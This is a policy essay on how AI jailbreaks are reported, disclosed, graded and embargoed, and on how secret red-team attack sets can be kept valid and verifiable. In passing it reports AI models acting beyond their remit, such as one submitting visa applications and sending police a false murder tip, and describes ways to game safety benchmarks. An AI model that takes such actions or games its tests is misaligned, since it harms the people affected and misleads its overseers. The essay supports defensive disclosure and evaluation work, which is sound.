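The three companies may not agree that a jailbreak is a flaw. A security hole lets an intruder do something a program's designers never meant to allow, whereas a jailbroken chatbot is still writing text in reply to a prompt, as it always does, and its answer is wrong only because the company has a policy against it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows somebody to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Google takes a narrower view. Its vulnerability programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack, and it directs reports of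 forbidden content elsewhere.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because repairing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. Even if Google is right, slow repairs are a reason for a longer embargo, and Google still needs to hear about a jailbreak before it can start repairing it. A better reason to exclude jailbreaks would be that a public programme could attract thousands of reports of trivial ones, but a company could deal with that by accepting only severe cases.

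### Finding someone to tell

A researcher can apply to join Anthropic's programme for weapons-related flaws in Claude. Google and SpaceXAI offer nothing similar. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

A Gemini user can report an answer by clicking a thumbs-down button and labelling it "Offensive/Unsafe", or by filling in a form explaining why it is illegal in the user's country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. The button produces no acknowledgement, the form comes with a warning that Google may not act on it, and neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

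SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience of one report, but the report was serious enough to deserve a proper answer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the explanation. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents its models' risks may be creating evidence of its own negligence, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that SpaceXAI reasoned this way, and an understaffed safety team would look the same from outside.

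ETSI's security baseline for AI requires a published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, as HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* explains, but a company could presumably leave jailbreaks out of its policy. A robustness standard should require the policy to cover jailbreaks.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most ask which model has the flaw, but not its version, the reporter's location or how the reporter reached the model, for instance through a website or inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details too. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, possessing the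 evidence can be a crime, but few of the forms warn people about this.

Researchers also take a legal risk when they look for jailbreaks, because asking a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who report security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called on developers to improve these protections. Most participants in a 2022 workshop that CSET helped to organise saw no need at the time to change anti-hacking laws for AI, so broader safe harbours are probably the quickest remedy.

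### Promising to keep quiet

Anthropic runs a closed programme for weapons-related jailbreaks and another, open to anyone, for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It opened the second after the dispute with the US government.

| | Weapons-related flaws | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | People whose application Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | None |
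| Payment | Yes; Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | None |
| Publishing the finding | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a repair | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Allowed |

OpenAI's programme for weapons-related flaws has similar terms, and its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

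The last row of the table matters most to the researcher with the invented jailbreak. After signing Anthropic's agreement, the researcher might breach it by warning Google and SpaceXAI, but without a warning their products would stay vulnerable. The safety programme therefore creates a strange incentive, because the researcher would do better to contact those two companies before signing anything.

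Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure, and doubt that the difference between the two programmes reflects how severe the risks are. After the government's action against Fable 5, the company badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. Another possible explanation is that developers can fix a software flaw found by a jailbroken model, but nobody can recall a published method for making a weapon. This is a good reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't justify stopping researchers from mentioning that a jailbreak existed after it has been fixed.

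Developers have a case for confidentiality. A confidentiality agreement discourages participants from publishing a working jailbreak before the company has blocked it. It also lets the company show them more. Anthropic, for example, has given participants access to unreleased safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more broadly in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies share less if they expect sharing to bring penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. A rule that exposed every candid exchange could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

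But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and may put off good researchers. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme to pay for reports of flaws, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away, and neither company publishes the number.

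Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt narrower confidentiality agreements now. Once a flaw is repaired or an agreed period ends, only full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret. Researchers could also inform governments and any other company whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want programmes to stay open all year and cover many types of harm, because some now run for only a month or two and cover a single product. These changes would preserve most of what developers say they need from confidentiality.

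### Grading the report

The company that receives a report usually also decides how serious the flaw is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. It has a reason to choose a low grade, because it can then keep saying that outside testers failed to break its safeguards. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that the developers listen but dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

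Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring them more money and credit, so neither side should decide the grade alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish grading criteria that an expert in, say, biosecurity could apply without help. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count these cases in its published statistics.

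Anthropic's draft severity scale could help companies use the same terms, but only for cybersecurity. Even with shared criteria, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI might give the hypothetical jailbreak different grades and all be right, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can give an attacker more help, and one company may have other safeguards that limit the damage. A coordinator should ask for the reasons behind each grade before assuming that the company that gave the lowest one is being dishonest.

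### Setting a date for publication

A deadline stops a company from delaying publication indefinitely. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026. The policy divides flaws into two classes.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause real harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. This includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses involving cyberattacks or biology. Transluce generally tells the developer first and, if the system is publicly available, waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If other systems may have the same vulnerability, Transluce may tell their developers too.

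Most of the flaws Transluce finds are behavioural, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but the definition requires a feasible fix. If Google is right that jailbreaks need long-term work, a universal jailbreak might not meet that definition, and the developer could then no longer count on advance notice or the 60 days. It would make more sense to base the classes on how much harm attackers could do, and to let the difficulty of the repair affect only the deadline.

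Transluce names five exceptions to its usual practice:

- It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models that nobody can patch.
- It may keep some attack prompts back so that it can check later whether a repair works.
- It may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers.
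- It may have signed an agreement, in return for special access, that prevents it from following the policy.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to open proper reporting channels. Using it for a weapons-related jailbreak would endanger the public more than the company, so Transluce would have to rely on its exception for harmful details there. The exception for signed agreements could greatly weaken the policy, because the testers with the deepest access to a system are also the most likely to have signed one.

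Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and carry out a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Two evaluators could presumably both comply while using different disclosure deadlines, so a robustness standard could cite AEF-1 for the duty to have a policy and set the maximum embargo separately.

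### Telling the other developers

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum includes jailbreaks among its examples. Companies that receive information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents. The Forum's lawyers and engineers built a system meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

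In May 2026 the Forum listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. Anthropic could therefore share the invented jailbreak through the Forum with Google, which doesn't accept such reports from the public. SpaceXAI was not on the list, although its Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum plans to include other leading developers.

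Outsiders know little about how much the members share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and says the exchange has supported safety improvements. It doesn't give the number of reports, how quickly they arrived or how many led to fixes. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. The two accounts could both be true, because the Forum's exchanges are confidential and the Longpre study looked at what happens to reports from outside. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it, and publishing simple counts would give attackers almost no help.

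In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that turns one form into a standard report for many recipients. It is meant to let people who find flaws share them without relying on companies to pass them on. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The reporter can then download the report or choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of the reports, so a break-in would do less damage.

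Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), which describes a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found before, and their comments improved the tool's form. At launch, FLARE-AI was only a demonstration, and just a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

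One of its connections is to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC staff will review a report, look for the same weakness in other products and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note about it. CERT/CC's involvement matters because a tool that only forwards reports can't decide who goes first, when the embargo ends or which company is stalling.

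Barton-Cooper and Gleave's medium-term proposal is a clearinghouse specifically for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade the reports against criteria that all the leading developers had helped write, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers supply, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix the flaws. Carnegie Mellon University notes that recent federal initiatives have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

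For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. They placed dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects what a small group of insiders wants and doesn't show that companies would use such systems if they were built.

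A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals, since it would hold details of unrepaired flaws. It could limit the risk by sending each company only the prompts that work on that company's models, and by deleting each prompt once it had confirmed the repair.

### Telling the government

On 9 October 2026 the White House told AI companies that they must immediately report incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House acted after Anthropic informed the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Another report from that day concerned an Anthropic model that had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force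 on advanced AI, wrote that reporting and repairing such incidents "is not optional". The leaders didn't explain how the government would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be.

The task force's statement doesn't define an incident either, so it is unclear whether a company has to report a jailbreak that a researcher found and nobody has misused. More detailed federal guidance followed later that month, but it is voluntary and mainly concerns models that act without instructions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the guidance doesn't treat actions directed by an attacker as the primary cause of a "control incident". The task force is also looking at jailbreaks, and has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents.

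Developers and safety researchers disagree about how much to report. The guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, and Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. The Frontier Model Forum prefers that companies share near misses voluntarily, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a legal duty to report.

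Honest reports carry legal risks too. Hoefer notes that a report that would help engineers prevent the next failure could also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. As a compromise, the law could stop courts from using the report itself against the company but still let them obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

A reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, the company discovered it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Requiring the company to report immediately after discovery would have shortened this delay of more than two months by a week or two at most. Standards should therefore also require companies to monitor their systems and to record how long each incident went undetected.

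Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, has required reports on vulnerabilities and incidents at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. Staged deadlines partly address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a rushed report will be unreliable, because the first notice can be short and the explanation can follow.

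### How long an embargo can hold

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, tested a well-organised embargo in October 2026. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a website's server. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that researchers at the security company Calif discovered them in August through a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and another organisation then verified them. Because such models can quickly write code to exploit a newly discovered flaw, the companies tried to keep everything secret until they could release the repairs and announcement together.

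The PHP security patches were due to be published at 2 pm GMT on 21 October. The day before, a Hacker News user revealed the flaws' CVE numbers, the kind of attack they allowed and the range of versions affected, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The post got the publication date wrong and overstated the official severity score. It contained no working attack, so it was near the bottom of the ladder of attack fidelity. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. Exploit code was also emerging.

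Attempts to exploit the flaws began before the public leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the Hacker News post. The attackers may have learned of the flaws through an earlier, private leak or found them independently, perhaps with AI. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true of August, but by mid-October attackers knew about them too.

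The embargo therefore lasted about seven to eleven weeks, depending on when in August Calif found the flaws, which is close to Transluce's 60-day limit. It was very useful, because the repairs were ready almost as soon as the public heard about the flaws. But widespread attempts to exploit them began shortly after the release, so website operators had very little time to install the repairs.

AI could shorten embargoes by making flaws harder to keep secret. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that somebody leaks a flaw or finds it independently. A 60-day embargo then holds about 64% of the time. If AI raises the weekly chance to 15%, a 60-day embargo holds only about 25% of the time, while a two-week embargo still holds about 72% of the time. These weekly rates are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from one case.

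Developers of hosted AI models can manage with shorter embargoes than PHP needed. On the day of the PHP release, website operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed correctly. An AI company can change its filters for all its customers at once. But when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the companies respond at different speeds, and an announcement by the fastest could alert attackers that the others' models may still be vulnerable.

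A standard could keep 60 days as the outer limit for a universal jailbreak, but require every affected developer to contain it within days, for instance by temporarily blocking more requests. The standard could also copy a condition in the PHP team's schedule, which let the team release the repairs early if details leaked or attacks began. That condition works only if whoever sees an attack recognises it and tells the coordinator. Amazon may have understood the attempt of 17 October only in hindsight. If Amazon had recognised it that day and the repairs had been ready, the PHP team could have released them before the Hacker News post appeared.

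## Keeping a test valid and checkable when its attacks are secret

Developers can train against published attacks, but if a laboratory keeps its attacks secret, everyone else has to trust its results. The laboratory can reduce the need for trust by committing to its attacks in advance and letting a second organisation repeat part of the test.

### Arrangements in use

If a test set is fully public, outsiders can rerun the test and dispute the grading, but a model may score well only because it recognises the prompts. This can happen without cheating, because companies train models on web text, which includes public test sets.

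Gray Swan publishes its method and results but keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets attacks from public contests and has held 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. Outsiders can enter a contest to see what kind of attack wins, and they can check a public log for revisions to the company's results, but they can't see which attacks ended up in a benchmark. The attacks are also not completely secret, since contestants know the ones they wrote and the developer of a hosted model receives every message sent to the model.

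Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a partly public benchmark. Experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and the company published 500 of them. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response would help someone do harm. Three AI models answer each question by majority vote, and the tested model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Outsiders can check whether the published questions are sensible and rerun the public half of the benchmark.

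However, the leaderboard gives only one combined score per model. GPT-6.2 Astra's risk score, for example, is 13.43. If half the prompts are public, the model could have scored about 13 on both halves, or 5 on the public half and 22 on the private half. The second result would suggest that it had learned the published prompts. Scale AI could report the two scores separately without revealing any private prompts.

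Outsiders can still find a flaw in the scoring by reading the published rules. Scale AI pairs its adversarial prompts with harmless ones to catch models that refuse too much. If a company's filter blocks an adversarial prompt before the model can answer, the model gets the best possible score for that prompt, but if the filter blocks a harmless prompt, Scale AI doesn't count it as a refusal. A developer could improve its risk score with a crude filter, without any penalty for the harmless prompts it blocks.

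Transluce keeps some attack prompts secret for a narrower purpose, to test whether a repair works. Suppose it has 40 working variations on a jailbreak and gives the developer 20. If the repair stops all 20 but only 8 of the ones held back, the developer has blocked particular prompts without fixing the weakness they exploit. Outsiders can check whether the published prompts still work, but they have to trust Transluce's results for the secret ones.

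### A procedure for secret attacks

Before testing, the laboratory should publish its classification of attacks, how many it will draw from each class, the scoring rules and the pass mark. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommend such pre-registration because it stops testers from choosing their criteria after seeing the results. Publishing the classification also lets outsiders spot a missing class of attack. But developers who read the scoring rules may train a model to satisfy the grader, so experts should grade a random sample of answers by hand.

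Next, the laboratory should write many more attacks than it needs, say 4,000, and draw 400 of them at random, with each class represented in its published proportion. If it picked them by hand, it could favour a client. To show that the draw was fair, it can number the 4,000 attacks first and then select 400 using a public random number, such as the result of a later lottery. If all 4,000 attacks are weak, the 400 will be too, and outsiders won't discover this until they see some of them.

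The laboratory should publish a cryptographic hash of the full collection before making the draw. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the laboratory later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the attacks haven't changed.

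Someone could guess a prompt built from public templates and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the published one, so the laboratory should add a long random string to each attack before hashing it. It should also hash each attack separately so it can release some and keep others secret. The companies that found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 haven't named the affected algorithms, so a cautious laboratory could publish hashes from two unrelated functions.

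A hash can't show that the laboratory kept the attacks secret or used them in the test. A dishonest laboratory could also commit to ten collections and later reveal only the one that suited it. A public, numbered list of commitments would expose the other nine. The laboratory should also commit to the model's answers and grades before it announces a score.

Secret attacks become less useful as they are reused. Suppose the laboratory tests a product every three months and replaces 100 of its 400 attacks each time. Each attack then stays in use for a year, and the developer may already have seen 300 of the 400 in any round. If the model does much better on those 300 than on the new ones, the old attacks have probably leaked, though the new ones may just be harder. The laboratory can check whether they are harder by running both groups on its own copy of an old open-weight model, which can't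 have changed.

When the laboratory retires an attack, it should publish the attack along with its random string, so that outsiders can check the hash and judge the attack's quality. A retired attack may still work on some systems, so the laboratory has to weigh the harm as it would for any other publication. It may only ever be able to show weapons-related attacks to vetted readers, who would then have to check the hashes on the public's behalf.

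A second organisation should then rerun a sample of the laboratory's attacks. This can reveal false reporting, but only new attacks can show whether the original ones were weak. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) draws a similar distinction between examining how a developer carried out an assessment and testing the same system with independent methods.

The second organisation should choose the sample itself, after the laboratory has committed to its results. If the laboratory misreported 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false result about 95% of the time. If it misreported only 1%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, and the developer may have changed a filter in the meantime, so one mismatch proves little. A pattern of mismatches that all favour the developer is much more suspicious. The rerun also increases the risk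 of a leak, because another organisation then holds the attacks.

### Leaks through the developer's own logs

Secret attacks are most likely to leak during the test itself. To test a hosted model, the laboratory normally has to send every attack to the developer's servers, where the developer can store it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent.

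That promise conflicts with live monitoring, which a robustness standard should also encourage. A security team that watches for jailbreaks will find the laboratory's attacks and block them, just as it should block a criminal's. The score will then improve in the next round even though nobody has cheated.

The laboratory could use accounts that the developer has agreed not to log, but the developer would then know which requests were part of the test and might treat them differently. Ordinary accounts avoid that problem but leave the attacks in the developer's logs. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test through unlogged accounts, send a small sample through ordinary ones with the developer's general permission, and retire every attack in that sample afterwards.

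Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding "canary" data to the test set. This could be a random string that appears nowhere else, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on the file. A developer can evade the check by deleting the string, or by using the attacks only to train a separate filter, which would leave no trace of them in the model. Failing to find a canary is therefore only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

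### Checking for overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the public attacks without learning to resist attacks in general. It will then do better on the public attacks than on secret attacks of the same kind. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 attacks and publishes 500 of them, chosen at random. A year later, a new model fails on 5 of the public attacks (1%) and 20 of the secret ones (4%).

If the true failure rate were the same for both halves, the best estimate of it would be 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. The standard error of the difference between the halves, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

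√(0.025 × 0.975 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0099

The observed difference is 0.03, so the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) is about 3. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 400 tests. With only 100 attacks in each half, the same failure rates would give a z-score of 1.4, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A laboratory that checks many models also needs to allow for false alarms. Among 50 models with no overfitting, about one would have a z-score above 2 by chance.

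The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Suppose the laboratory wrote 100 families of ten similar attacks, and all ten in a family usually succeed or fail together. Each half then has only about 50 independent results, and the z-score falls to about 1. The laboratory should publish or withhold each family as a whole. If it publishes five attacks from a family, a model can learn how to resist the other five, and the overfitting won't show up as a gap.

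Even a real gap between the public and private scores may have an innocent explanation. The private attacks may be newer or harder, although a random split makes that unlikely. The laboratory may have used different versions of its grader on the two halves. The developer may also have blocked the public attacks on purpose, because criminals can read them too. That protects users, but the public score would then overstate how well the model resists other attacks.

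An older model can help identify the cause. If a model released before the attacks became public fails on 4% of the attacks in each half, the halves are probably equally hard, and the newer model's gap most likely comes from exposure to the public attacks. The laboratory can also reword the public attacks. If the newer model's failure rate then rises from 1% to 4%, the model was probably recognising the original wording. Even if there is no gap, the test may be unsound, because the private attacks may have leaked as well. Whatever the cause of a gap, a standard should apply its pass mark to the private score.

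### How auditors can vouch for secret evidence

Financial auditors read confidential accounts and publish an opinion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do something similar. The company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. In most cases, another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the main steps.

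An auditor's opinion is worth more if the auditor saw more, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of the system, with a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal documents and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
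| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When the attacks are secret, level 2 is much more useful than level 1. A level 1 auditor can run private tests but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for cherry-picked results, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 would not be possible before 2027, even with significant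 investment.

The audit cost estimates are very rough, but they are high compared with the cost of the tests. FAR.AI spent about $5,000 on its random attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even the cheapest audit could cost 60 times as much. Auditing a laboratory's procedure once a year may make more sense than auditing each test.

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want alternatives to companies paying for their own audits. They also propose an oversight body to inspect auditors' work, for instance by having someone else repeat an audit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing, so there is reason for some caution about how much of it they recommend.

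### Testing without sharing the model or the attacks

Technical methods might eventually replace some of this trust. On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on them for more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement that would suit secret attacks well, in which the developer doesn't share its model with the auditor and the auditor doesn't share its tests with the developer. One way is to run both inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the agreed results, so the attacks never reach the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

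Some modern chips can prove that the expected model is running and that nobody has tampered with the code. But users have to trust the manufacturer, the chips offer limited protection against physical attacks, and current versions generally can't handle the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Producing such a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

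Another approach is to run the same input again and compare the answers. The answers can differ even when nobody has cheated, partly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result. A researcher at the workshop presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running already looks feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof could stop a developer from giving testers a better-protected version than its customers get. But it would have to cover the filters around the model too, or the developer could loosen a filter after the test without invalidating the proof. Many technical proof methods aren't ready for large-scale use, so a standard written now should rely on audits and contracts, and accept technical proofs as they become practical.

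### What developers may redact

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both let developers redact the safety documents they have to publish. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same clause.

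Large developers need to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and results, so a company could leave out an awkward finding without redacting anything. California's and New York's laws both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that gave only the public half of a test might break that rule, but someone would have to discover the omission before the rule could be enforced. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's doesn't. However, New York's new oversight office may require developers to report or publish more.

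The European Commission says the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These providers may omit details from their published summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also report to the AI Office, so its staff can compare those reports with the public summaries. The redaction clauses in California and New York law don't assign anyone to make that comparison.

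The public usually can't tell from a blacked-out passage whether the company had a good reason to hide it, but some redactions are more suspicious than others. Publishing a working prompt can be dangerous, whereas the number of attacks tried and the date of the test rarely help an attacker much. A company that publishes its failure rate for biology but removes the one for cybersecurity should have to explain the difference. Public safety is also a weak reason to hide the existence of a flaw that the company says it has fixed.

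A standard could make redactions easier to check by requiring the company to label each one with a reason and to publish a hash of the full document on the same day as the redacted version. A regulator could later use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't changed the unredacted copy it kept.

An independent reader with both versions could then check a random sample of the redactions. If all 30 in a sample were justified, the formula for a clean test would show, at 95% confidence, that at most about 10% of all the redactions were unjustified. The reader should still check every redaction in the test results, because a company may need to hide only one number, and a random sample could easily miss it.
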